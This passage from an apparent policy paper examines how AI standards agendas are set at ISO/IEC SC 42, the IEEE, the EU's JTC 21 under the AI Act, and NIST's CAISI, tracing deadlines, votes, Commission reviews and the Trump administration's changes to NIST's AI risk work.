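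Finally, the project must keep to a timetable. ISO and IEC automatically cancel any project that has not reached its final approval stage within 36 months. An international standard must also reach the enquiry stage, when all national bodies vote on the draft, six months before that limit. It can get one extension of up to 12 months. Even before the limit, a committee must cancel a project that has missed its target dates and no longer has the support a new proposal would need.

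A fixed time limit helps anyone who wants a project to fail, because delay can get it cancelled. If the secretariat proposes to move a committee draft forward, two participating members can insist on discussing it at a meeting first. The leadership can resist, because it alone judges whether there is consensus, and under the Directives sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". If the project is cancelled, its supporters can submit a new proposal, but they have to find the experts and the votes again.

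SC 42 used to have more freedom to extend projects. In October 2024 it gave five projects more time, in three cases over the objection of a national body. One of the five was the standard on AI-enhanced nudging, whose publication date moved to April 2027.

### What happened to actual proposals

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) records the decisions of that October 2024 meeting, held near Versailles, and names the countries that objected. The committee agreed to hold ballots on six proposals, five of them despite objections. The United Kingdom and the United States each opposed four. The proposal for guidance on the quality of generative AI output had the most opponents (Australia, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States), and four more countries abstained. Germany and the United Kingdom objected to a template for documenting the ethical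 implications of an AI application.

The following year's business plan lists machine-learning model descriptions, human-machine teaming and generative AI output among the new areas of work. Generative AI output made the list despite four objections from countries with large AI industries, which is consistent with Büthe and Mattli's report that launching a project at ISO or IEC is easy. The plan does not mention the ethics template, but it lists areas of work, not every project, so the omission does not prove that the ballot failed.

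These documents are better evidence of which ideas became projects than of which did not. The resolutions give no reasons for the objections, and the business plans give the number of projects that SC 42 added but not the number of proposals that its members refused. A working group had also recommended each of the six proposals. A national body can submit a proposal without a recommendation, but if a working group declined to recommend an idea and no national body then submitted it, the idea would not appear in the resolutions.

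The committee narrowed, merged or passed on several subjects, mostly for ordinary reasons that are visible in the record. At the same meeting, SC 42 excluded the efficiency of model training from a project on lightweight AI systems, and its 2025 plan lists a separate project on that subject. It also turned a project on verifying and validating AI systems into one part of a larger series on testing.

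ISO/IEC JTC 1's *5-9 May 2025, Singapore* (2025) records that JTC 1 called on SC 42 and SC 39, its subcommittee for sustainability and data centres, to consider a project on energy-efficient or "green" AI. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *4 – 8 May 2026, São Paulo, Brazil* (2026) reports that JTC 1 gave a related subject, resource-efficient software, to SC 39, which plans a technical report with help from SC 42's experts. That subject came from a public consultation, not the 2025 call, so the planned report does not show that JTC 1 reduced green AI to guidance.

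Creating a new committee changes who controls a subject. In January 2025 ISO's board ratified a new JTC 1 subcommittee, SC 44, for consumer protection and privacy by design, and gave its secretariat to the British standards body. Proposals on that subject now have an obvious destination other than SC 42. In November 2025 JTC 1 added a temporary group on neuromorphic computing, which imitates the structure of the brain. The board's approval is not automatic. ISO's *TMB 決議 2026* (2026), a bilingual collection of its resolutions, shows that in 2026 the board refused a new subcommittee on testing refrigeration components, a subject unrelated to AI.

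### The IEEE's procedure

At the IEEE, a person with an idea for a standard looks for a sponsor, a standards committee within one of the IEEE's technical societies, such as the Computer Society. The sponsor submits a project authorisation request that sets out the standard's title, scope and purpose, and why it is needed. The request also states whether individuals or organisations will vote. The New Standards Committee (NesCom) reviews the request and makes a recommendation to the IEEE Standards Association's Standards Board, which decides whether to approve the project.

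The members at large do not vote on whether to open the project, so a few people control this stage. A sponsor can decline the idea, although the proposer may then try another society. NesCom can ask for a narrower or clearer scope, or point to an overlap with existing work, and the board can refuse the project. A small group of enthusiasts can start a project more easily at the IEEE than at SC 42, because they need one willing sponsor rather than five countries that can supply experts.

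An authorisation normally lasts four years, and the sponsor can ask for an extension. When the draft is ready, the sponsor forms a balloting group in which no single interest should dominate. At least 75 per cent of the group must return a ballot, fewer than 30 per cent of those may abstain, and at least 75 per cent of the yes and no votes must be in favour. If 80 of 100 people return a ballot and 8 of them abstain, the draft needs 54 of the remaining 72 votes, so 19 opponents can block it. ISO and IEC apply a similar threshold to a finished draft.

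In an individual project each person has one vote, so several employees of one large employer can each vote, though they must disclose their affiliation. An entity project prevents this by giving each company, agency or other organisation a single vote. However, entity projects are less open to people without institutional backing, because organisations have to pay for the appropriate membership. An unaffiliated academic or a small charity may be unable to take part.

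The 7000 series shows what this openness produces. The IEEE launched an initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems in 2016, and the first 15 projects in the series, numbered P7000 to P7014, covered subjects that other standards bodies had hardly touched. By early 2025 nine of them had become published documents:

- 7010, on measuring the effects of AI on human well-being (2020)
- 7000, on ethical concerns in system design, 7001, on transparency, 7005, on employers' handling of workers' data, and 7007, on concepts for ethical robotics (2021)
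- 7002, on data privacy (2022)
- 7003, on algorithmic bias, 7009, on fail-safe design, and 7014, on systems that imitate empathy (2024)

Those not completed by then included P7008 on nudging by robots and AI systems, P7011 on the trustworthiness of news sources and P7013 on automated facial analysis. Readers cannot tell from a gap in the catalogue whether the sponsor withdrew the project, the authorisation expired or the volunteers stopped participating. Because volunteers do the drafting, researchers should rule out the last explanation before suspecting suppression. All three subjects had been authorised as projects, so whatever stopped them came later. Nudging is still a subject of standardisation, since SC 42 has its own project on it.

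ISO and IEC can also adopt an existing IEEE standard, as they did in 2022 with IEEE 7000, which became ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. Since October 2026, a single adoption process has applied to documents from outside bodies. Any participating member or category A liaison of the relevant committee, including the IEEE at SC 42, may propose a document for adoption. The committee then considers whether it is relevant to the committee's programme and fills a specific gap. This may be the more promising route when fewer than five countries are willing to draft a standard on a subject, because the document is already written.

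## Who decides what the EU AI Act's standards cover?

SC 42 and the IEEE take up a subject only when someone proposes it. JTC 21 takes proposals too, but its most important projects are based on a list that the European Commission drew up. The list concerns high-risk AI systems, the AI Act's category for systems used in sensitive fields such as hiring, education, policing and migration, and for AI that works as a safety component in a regulated product.

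### From the Act to the Official Journal

Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act set out the main requirements for high-risk systems in general terms, and standards are supposed to supply the technical detail. EU product law has divided the work this way since 1985. The Commission first drafts a standardisation request. It consults the standards bodies and the EU-funded organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental groups, and it obtains the opinion of a committee of member states. CEN and CENELEC can then accept or refuse the request. They accepted the first request on AI, issued in 2023.

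JTC 21 turns the subjects on the list into projects, and its working groups write the drafts. National standards bodies vote and comment on each draft at the public enquiry, and normally hold a second, formal vote once the committee has dealt with the comments. The Commission checks the standard against the Act and the request and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. A member state or the European Parliament can still object after that, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

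The Commission therefore controls the list at the start and the citation at the end. In between, it sends observers who do not vote or draft. Seven of its officials had this role in JTC 21 in late 2025, according to its reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry. In the reply, the Commission maintains that it has no power over the technical content once the legal conditions are met. If the standards fall short, it can issue its own "common specifications" under Article 41 of the Act. It had no plans to write any, but would reconsider if JTC 21's standards failed its assessment.

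This resembles Romer and Rosenthal's take-it-or-leave-it model, with JTC 21 making the offer and the Commission accepting or rejecting it. The Commission's bargaining position depends on its fallback. If the legal deadline is close and the Commission has no specifications ready, rejecting a weak standard leaves companies with nothing to follow.

### The ten subjects and Article 40(2)

The Commission made its first request in May 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), numbered C(2025) 3871, replaced that request to match the final text of the Act. It kept the same ten subjects:

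1. risk management
2. governance and quality of datasets
3. record-keeping through logging
4. transparency and information for users
5. human oversight
6. accuracy
7. robustness
8. cybersecurity
9. quality management by providers, including monitoring after a system is on the market
10. conformity assessment

For the first nine subjects, the decision asks for at least one harmonised standard, with other documents if necessary. For conformity assessment, it accepts either a harmonised standard or another kind of deliverable, so guidance could cover that subject instead.

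The list differs from what the Act says a request should contain. Article 40(2), as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40*, obliges the Commission to issue requests covering all the requirements for high-risk systems. The ten items omit one of these requirements, technical documentation, although the decision's annex asks for specifications for all of Articles 9 to 15, which include it. The Commission also added quality management and conformity assessment, which the Act deals with elsewhere.

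Article 40(2) also calls for requests on the obligations of companies that provide general-purpose AI models, "as applicable", but none of the ten subjects concerns these models. The words "as applicable" give the Commission some discretion, and MLex's *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission has chosen to test a code of practice first.

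The Act gives the Commission less discretion over energy. The request "shall also ask for deliverables" on reporting and documentation that would help to reduce the energy and other resources that high-risk systems consume, and on the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models. Energy is not among the ten subjects either. However, *Energy and resource efficiency*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, states that one of the Commission's requests does address it and that the standards are still pending. JTC 21 has its own project on the environmental impact of AI.

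The timing explains much of the mismatch. Parliament and the Council added the chapter on general-purpose models while they were amending the Commission's 2021 proposal, and the Commission had fixed its list before they finished. The June 2025 revision was an obvious chance to update the list, but the decision states that the scope should stay the same and gives no reason. The Commission may have been reluctant to add subjects to a programme that was already late. But the Act itself demands work on energy, so nobody needs to search for a hidden grievance here, unlike in most cases of a missing subject.

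JTC 21 can work on subjects outside the ten in the Commission's request. In 2026, for example, it published EN 18274, on the competence of professional AI ethicists. The request still affects priorities, because the Commission presses for the standards it requested and only requested standards can become harmonised.

### National votes and international texts

After the Commission chooses the subjects, national standards bodies still have to agree to the projects. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2480* (2022) changed who may vote on requested standards. Since 9 July 2023, only the national bodies of countries in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) may decide whether to accept a request, whether to accept the new work items needed to fulfil it, and whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the standards themselves (CEN-CENELEC, 2023).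 The British and Turkish bodies, which also belong to CEN and CENELEC, can contribute to the technical work but cannot vote on whether to open a requested project.

When the member states adopted the regulation, Agence Europe (2022) reported that the purpose was to stop standards bodies from outside the EU from hindering work the Commission had asked for. A recital quoted by EU Monitor gives a more positive reason, that national bodies are "best placed" to take account of the Union's interests and values and of the public interest. The regulation sorts voters by the country of their standards body, not by who employs the experts, so a US company with a German subsidiary can still work through the German mirror committee.

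Opening a project seems to have been harder in JTC 21 than at ISO or IEC, where Büthe and Mattli found it easy. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) wrote in a 2024 policy brief that consensus on new work items for the AI Act, and on their scope, had often been hard to reach, and that the disputes had caused delays. A request therefore guarantees that JTC 21 will discuss a subject, but leaves the committee plenty to argue about when it defines the project.

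The committee can save time by adopting a text from ISO and IEC. Under its terms of reference, it must consider relevant international standards, including those of SC 42. The two committees run some projects in parallel, with ISO/IEC in the lead, including the logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970. ETUC expected this standard to support at least part of Article 12, the Act's record-keeping requirement, if the Commission assessed it favourably.

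When JTC 21 adopts such a text, it also inherits SC 42's choices. SC 42's members approved the project's scope under their own rules, which require five countries to supply experts, and its working group decided what the first draft contained. The US and Chinese standards bodies can vote in SC 42 but not in JTC 21. An ISO/IEC-led project therefore gives non-EEA bodies back some of the influence over European standards that Regulation 2022/2480 was meant to keep within the EEA. The EEA bodies can still refuse to adopt the result, or write a European standard to cover what it omits, but both options take time.

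The June 2025 decision is meant to limit this. It allows harmonised standards to be based on ISO or IEC texts only if they are compatible with the AI Act's purpose and approach, which includes being consistent with the Act's definitions and obligations and with the Union's values.

### How the Commission changed the committee's work

The Commission has applied this condition to ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's best-known standard, and ruled it unsuitable for satisfying Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. It found "foundational differences" between the standard and the article in their concepts of risk and in the purpose of the management system.

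ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad and can fall on the organisation's own objectives. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), the Commission was preparing in late 2024 to settle the definition for JTC 21 through its amended request, with risk meaning the probability of harm combined with its severity. Under the ISO definition, a company could manage its commercial uncertainties very well and still pay little attention to a small group of people whom its system treats badly, whereas the Commission's definition would require it to start from harm.

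JTC 21 therefore could not rely on a finished international standard to meet Article 17 and had to write EN 18286. A public authority had widened the committee's agenda, but this gave the committee an extra project when it was short of experts.

In February 2025 the Commission reviewed every draft harmonised standard for the Act at once. About a dozen officials from its digital department and the JRC took part. They used a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC, whose criteria include whether a draft is consistent with EU law, whether it leaves room for arbitrary choices, and whether other people could reproduce its tests. The review found problems with the level of technical detail, the way the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

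The Commission later examined a working draft on cybersecurity and listed the improvements it needed to become a harmonised standard. The drafters responded with what ETUC called a "comprehensive redrafting exercise". From late 2025, the Commission also planned to assess all the requested standards before the public enquiry, so national bodies would vote on texts it had already examined.

These episodes are hard to reconcile with the Commission's position that it does not interfere with the substance of standards. Formally, it only advises. But drafters who know that the Commission can refuse to cite a standard have good reason to follow its advice, which is an example of the rule of anticipated reactions. The Commission also has a legal reason to be strict, because in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and stressed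 the Commission's responsibility for monitoring their development.

Hennessy and Mügge (2026), in *European standardization in flux*, conclude that the EU has "a range of robust tactics" for intervening in standard-setting, but warn that using them might damage the integrity and legitimacy of European standardisation. That warning is fair, but without the Commission's ruling, ISO/IEC 42001, which is based on a different idea of risk, might have become the normal way to comply with the Act.

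### Time pressure and the October 2025 decision

The first request gave CEN and CENELEC until April 2025. In September 2024 they told the Commission about significant delays. The new request, adopted on 23 June 2025, extended the deadline only to 31 August, ten weeks after its adoption. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline too.

In mid-October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to make the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. The boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of experts already active in the committee. This group would finish six of the most delayed drafts and then send them to the working groups "for information and final comments". If a draft passed its public enquiry, CEN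 and CENELEC would publish it without a formal vote and deal with the enquiry comments in the next version.

A critic could object that the first measure gives a few people the advantage of writing the text. Other members of a working group see the draft only after its structure is settled, and a newcomer who wants to raise a neglected risk has little chance of joining the small group. In a headline, MLex described the decision as a "pause of consensus process" with "international fallout".

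CEN-CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary, that the working groups would still see every draft, and that the enquiry remained open to all. It had also consulted the organisations that represent consumers, workers and small businesses. Commission officials supported the boards' decision at the Copenhagen meeting in November. The decision can also be defended on practical grounds, since a large group can take years to finish a text, and late standards also harm the people the Act is meant to protect.

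Skipping the formal vote matters more for agenda control than the small group does. Suppose several countries ask at the enquiry for a clause on a risk that the draft leaves out. Normally the committee would consider the request, revise the text and hold the formal vote. Under the October measures, a country that votes yes with comments gets a published standard without the clause and a promise that the committee will consider it next time. To insist on the clause now, the country has to vote against the whole draft. This puts national bodies in the same position as Romer and Rosenthal's residents, who can only accept or reject the budget.

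National bodies rejected the draft of EN 18286, the first of the requested standards to reach public enquiry. The enquiry closed in January 2026. The draft attracted 1,288 comments and failed both tests, one based on the number of national bodies in favour and the other on the populations they represent. The committee's editor proposed answers to the comments, and the working group scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March to discuss requests for reconsideration. The shortcut in the October measures required a positive enquiry, so the draft did not qualify for it at this attempt. Time pressure did not make the national bodies accept a text they disliked. However, a standard that barely passes its enquiry would be a better test of the October measures, because the losing side's comments would then have to wait.

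### What happened to the risk catalogue

The catalogue of AI risks was set aside earlier, also for lack of time, in favour of the risk management standard, prEN 18228 ("prEN" marks a draft). That standard describes a process in which the provider has to identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and determine whether what remains is acceptable. The draft explicitly covers the needs of vulnerable people. A catalogue would add a list of specific risks for every provider to check, so that less would depend on which risks each provider happens to think of.

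In July 2026 JTC 21's programme included a planned technical report called "AI Risks - Check List for AI Risks Management", which is listed in *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's government portal on quality and standards. The catalogue probably became this report, though that inference rests on the report's title and subject. The committee may have registered the project before the risk management standard, since the project has the lower number in the CEN-CENELEC database.

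If the checklist is the catalogue's successor, the committee has kept its promise to return to the subject, and "postponed" is still accurate. But the checklist is in a technical report, which sets no requirements. A provider could ignore an item on it and still pass an audit against the risk management standard, unless that standard required the same thing. Whether this counts as a loss depends on what the contributors originally wanted. A list of risks goes out of date quickly, so there is a reasonable case for keeping it in a document the committee can revise without reopening the standard.

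### The standards and the deadlines in 2026

The table combines the February 2026 newsletter from ETUC with the July data sheet from Portail Qualité.

| Requested subject | Project | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft issued for enquiry in May |
| Datasets | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias | Both still drafts in July |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1, with ISO/IEC 24970 | Both still drafts in July |
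| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Still a draft in July |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Still a draft in July |
| Accuracy and robustness | Part 2 of prEN 18229 until the series was reorganised | Working group's text due to go to the Commission in February |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Still a draft in July |
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Failed its enquiry, then published in July |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Still a draft in July |

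The enquiry date for risk management comes from CEN-CENELEC's draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026). In February the trustworthiness series had two parts, one on logging, transparency and human oversight and the other on accuracy and robustness. By July, logging, transparency and human oversight each had a separate part. The data sheet doesn't list accuracy and robustness, but it names only 17 of JTC 21's 35 unfinished projects, so the omission isn't evidence that the committee dropped either subject.

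CEN-CENELEC announced the publication of EN 18286 on 31 July 2026 as the first standard in support of the AI Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from its research service last updated on 21 October 2026, dates the publication to October and reports that all the other requested standards were still in development. Neither source mentions a citation of EN 18286 in the Official Journal, and publication alone does not give a company that follows the standard a presumption of conformity.

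By then the European Parliament and Council had postponed some of the AI Act's rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, amended Article 113 of the Act. The rules for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I apply a year later than planned, from 2 August 2028. In the recitals, the legislators give the late standards and delays in setting up the national authorities as reasons.

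In November 2025, the Commission proposed that the high-risk rules start to apply once standards and other support were ready, and no later than set dates. This would have given anyone who wanted the obligations to start later a reason to slow the standards down. The final law has fixed dates instead, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) points out, so delaying a standard does not delay the obligations.

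The postponement still has a drawback, because it lets more high-risk systems reach the market before the rules begin to apply. Those systems are exempt from most of the rules until their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The new dates also give the Commission more leverage over JTC 21. With more than a year left, it can reject a weak draft or write common specifications without leaving companies with nothing to follow when the rules take effect. The extra time makes the case for skipping the formal vote weaker than it was in October 2025. Companies need time to put a standard into practice, but a vote on the revised text would take up only part of the extra sixteen months.

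The same regulation gave the Commission a new duty under Article 40(2) to request standards or other documents that help companies comply jointly with the AI Act and the product laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. Legislators have thus given JTC 21 and other committees a new subject. The June 2025 request expires on 28 February 2027, and if the remaining standards are not finished by then, the Commission will have to extend or replace it. It could then add energy or general-purpose models to the list, or leave them out again.

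## Who decides which AI risks NIST works on?

Legislators, White House officials, the Commerce Secretary and NIST's own managers together decide what NIST's staff work on. As a government agency, NIST can't refuse an instruction from Congress or the president the way CEN and CENELEC could have refused the European Commission's list of subjects.

### Congress, the White House and public comment

Congress gives NIST its permanent duties. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 ordered NIST to develop the AI Risk Management Framework and listed aspects of trustworthiness for the framework to define, including safety, security, fairness and bias. A president can't remove items from that list without a new law. Misinformation, workforce diversity and climate change aren't on the list, so any coverage of them was NIST's own choice, and a later administration could tell the agency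 to stop.

Congress also controls the money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the budget of the Commerce Department centre that tests advanced AI models at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. A draft bill called the Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Nobody had introduced that bill, so in late June 2026 some lawmakers tried to add a similar sum to another bill in the House Science Committee. Two people familiar with the discussions told Transformer that a procedural rule stopped the amendments before they were formally introduced. If they are right, this was a nondecision in the strict sense, because no member had to vote against the money and there is no recorded defeat. The rule may have had nothing to do with AI.

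Presidents act faster, through executive orders and plans. Joe Biden's October 2023 order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, named "fraud, discrimination, bias, and disinformation" among the harms that irresponsible use could worsen. Donald Trump revoked it on returning to office in January 2025 and published an AI Action Plan that July. NIST's slide deck *The International AI Standards Landscape* reports that the plan gave the agency 31 actions to lead and 15 to support. These assignments leave NIST's staff little time to work on other subjects.

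The public is usually consulted after somebody has chosen the subject. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) describes an 18-month process to which more than 240 organisations contributed. NIST issued a request for information, held three workshops, took comments on a concept paper and two drafts, and put the feedback on its website. Sending NIST a comment about a neglected risk is far easier than persuading a national mirror committee to propose a standard on it, but NIST is free to ignore the comment.

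### NIST and the American vote at SC 42

NIST decides what goes into its own frameworks, within those limits, but it doesn't decide how the United States votes at SC 42. The American mirror committee belongs to INCITS, an ANSI-accredited standards organisation whose members are mostly technology companies, and NIST's staff take part alongside them. *Small yards, big tents* (Kerry, 2024) describes the whole American standards system as industry-led, with the government acting mainly as a convenor and stakeholder. A White House instruction to NIST therefore doesn't bind the American vote, and attributing the four US objections at SC 42's October 2024 meeting to NIST would require further evidence.

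NIST's influence there comes mostly from the work it contributes. Its slides list contributions to more than a dozen SC 42 projects, including ones on risks in generative AI, red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and AI incident reporting, for which NIST supplies the editor. By paying people to draft, the agency can keep work on a subject going. It could also let that work stall by reassigning them, without the decision appearing in any ballot.

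The slides also invite readers to "Help form coalitions to push back on ill-founded work", without specifying which work is ill-founded. The phrase could cover both ordinary technical criticism and organised opposition to a subject, and telling them apart would require looking at particular cases.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST in November 2023 to test advanced models and write guidance on their risks. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick converted it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick argued that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation for too long, and wanted the centre to help American companies innovate while keeping their systems secure.

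The centre's name no longer includes the word "safety", but much of its testing continued. According to NIST, its tasks include making voluntary agreements for access to models before their release and testing for cyber, chemical and biological risks. They also include evaluating foreign models for security flaws and "malign foreign influence", so the centre again covers one kind of misleading content, under a different name.

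The centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence". Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. The new vocabulary therefore doesn't remove any subject from NIST's duties.

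NIST made a less conspicuous but more substantive change to the wording of its cooperative research agreement with outside scientists in its consortium. Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST had sent them a new version with no mention of AI safety, responsible AI or AI fairness, and had asked them to give priority to reducing "ideological bias". NIST had also removed language about labelling synthetic content and tracking where content comes from. The scientists could still study these subjects elsewhere, but NIST had stopped asking for this work four months before anything similar was publicly announced in the Action Plan.

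In April 2026 the centre lost its new director, the AI researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In a letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna wrote that many attributed this to the administration's hostility towards Burns's former employer, the AI company Anthropic (Khanna, 2026). The Commerce Department told The Daily Signal that it had decided to move in a different direction, and praised the scientific leadership of his replacement, Chris Fall. Fall resigned within months, and the head of NIST became acting director.

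In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported, citing The Information, that three senior officials of the centre would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the director of its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that they feared the centre's findings "could be altered or muted" to suit the technology industry, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. Departures and vacancies slow all the centre's work, so they don't show whether anyone wanted to drop particular risks.

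### Who sees the test results

The centre's evaluations have also become harder to read about. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, set up a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". NIST's director is among the officials consulted on designing the process, but the NSA's director does not have to consult NIST's director about a particular model. Companies can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing.

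A week later the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while the order took effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who should review models and how much the public should see. Some secrecy is reasonable because a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers would help attackers.

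Objections came from both parties. In *CAISI Letter* (2026), addressed to Cairncross and Kratsios, Republican Senator Ted Budd argued that published research helps American developers of models and benchmarks to compete. His office announced the letter in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Khanna complained that the centre had stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The case for secrecy is much weaker for that work, because a finding that a chatbot repeats government propaganda doesn't help an attacker.

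In August the administration finalised the voluntary testing framework that the June order called for, but it had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records and reached an agreement with the government that month. But the administration later declined to hand over key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. Anyone who wants the government to test for another risk can't check whether the framework already includes it.

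### Has NIST revised the framework?

The Action Plan told NIST to revise its risk management framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". In August 2026, thirteen months later, NIST was still posting the unrevised 2023 text, under a notice that quoted the instruction and stated that "A revised version is in progress."

The administration's reason was free speech. It argued in the plan that government policy must not interfere with free expression in AI, and that the systems the government buys should reflect truth instead of a social agenda. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the same motive for an order, also from July 2025, against federal use of models with "ideological biases or social agendas". On this view, an official framework that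 treats misinformation as a risk encourages companies to suppress lawful opinions. This is a serious argument about misinformation but a poor one about climate change, because measuring the electricity a model uses restricts nobody's speech.

The framework itself also supports the opposing view. It warns that AI systems without proper controls can "amplify, perpetuate, or exacerbate inequitable or undesirable outcomes", and it lists harm to the environment among the risks that organisations should manage. It is meant to help companies notice such harms before they cause them, but it is voluntary, so a company that disagrees can ignore the passage.

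How much the revision removes will depend on how literally NIST reads the instruction. The framework's executive summary uses none of the three terms, though it discusses inequitable outcomes and sustainability. Elsewhere, the framework recommends that organisations prioritise workforce diversity, equity and inclusion, a passage that would clearly have to go. It also recommends that they assess the environmental impact of training and running their models, but it doesn't call this climate change, so an editor could follow the instruction and keep the recommendation. The instruction doesn't mention the Generative AI Profile, a companion document NIST published in July 2024, which covers misinformation more prominently than the framework does, under the heading of information integrity.

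### What NIST added

While these subjects were in doubt, NIST took on more work on security and measurement. In July 2026 it launched the AI Technology Evaluation, which supplies exclusive data for grading models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). In November it released a draft classification of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them, and invited comments until 18 December (NIST, 2026). The draft concentrates on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and uses "SI" throughout. NIST had published an earlier edition under the heading of AI, so its work on this subject expanded under a new name.

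NIST gave AI agents their own programme in 2026. In January, CAISI asked the public how to secure them, and in February it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards, open technical protocols and research on agents' security and identity. The two main uses for agents in NIST's strategy are raising manufacturing productivity and protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. According to NIST's slides, staff work on protocols "sometimes created outside formal SDOs" (standards development organisations). If a few companies write a protocol that everyone adopts, those companies decide which safeguards agents support by default, without a vote by any national body.

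The "zero drafts" pilot works in the opposite direction, feeding NIST's texts into formal standards bodies. NIST chooses a topic, publishes a concept note or an outline, and collects comments by email and in listening sessions. It then writes a draft, takes more comments, and submits the text to a standards body through the usual channels. NIST designed the pilot because people in the field repeatedly said that they urgently needed some standards and that more kinds of expert should help write them. The pilot lets groups such as small charities comment on an outline even if they could not pay for three years of committee meetings.

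The pilot also gives NIST some control over the agenda, including the advantage of writing the first draft. NIST offered four topics:

- documentation of datasets and models
- testing and evaluation
- technical measures against the risks of synthetic content
- concepts and terms for the parts of AI systems and the people involved

NIST went ahead with documentation and testing and left aside synthetic content and terminology. It seems to have postponed the latter two rather than suppressed them. A pilot with limited staff can't cover every topic at once, and hardly anybody opposes work on terminology. One might still suspect a political motive for leaving out synthetic content, since it is the topic closest to misinformation and NIST had already dropped it from the consortium agreement.

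NIST has published reasons for some of its other priorities. Its slides list security, privacy and testing methods among the topics that urgently need standards and that standards bodies can start on now. NIST judges that energy use needs more scientific work first, and that explaining how AI systems reach their outputs needs even more. The slides postdate the Action Plan, so NIST was still describing energy use as a subject that needs a standard after the White House had told it to remove climate change from the framework.

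| Subject | Earlier text | Later text | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Biden's order named disinformation as a harm; the 2024 profile covers information integrity | Action Plan tells NIST to remove references from the framework | White House ordered deletion; no revised framework by August 2026 |
| Diversity | Framework asks organisations to give priority to workforce diversity | Same text in August 2026 | White House ordered deletion; text still in place |
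| Climate and energy | Framework asks for an assessment of environmental impact | Same text in August 2026; slides list energy use as needing a standard | White House ordered deletion of "climate change"; energy remains |
| Bias and fairness | Framework and consortium agreement both cover fairness | Framework unchanged; agreement asks for less "ideological bias" | NIST dropped fairness from the agreement only |
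| Synthetic content | Consortium agreement covers labelling and origin of content | Agreement omits both; no zero draft under way | NIST deleted it from the agreement and postponed the draft |
| Cyber, chemical and biological abilities | Safety Institute tests advanced models | CAISSI's tasks include the same tests; the NSA has the main say on cyber | Testing continues, but the public sees less |
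| Attacks on AI systems | Earlier NIST classification | 2026 draft concentrates on agents and uses "SI" | NIST renamed and expanded it |

### Is a public instruction a nondecision?

The Action Plan's instruction was an ordinary decision. The White House published it, named the subjects, gave its reasons and told an agency to act, so Dahl could have recorded it as a decision the White House won. It would count as a nondecision only under the broad definition Bachrach and Baratz gave in 1970, which Wolfinger objected to. Publicity also helps the losing side, who know exactly what to contest and can take it to Congress or the next president.

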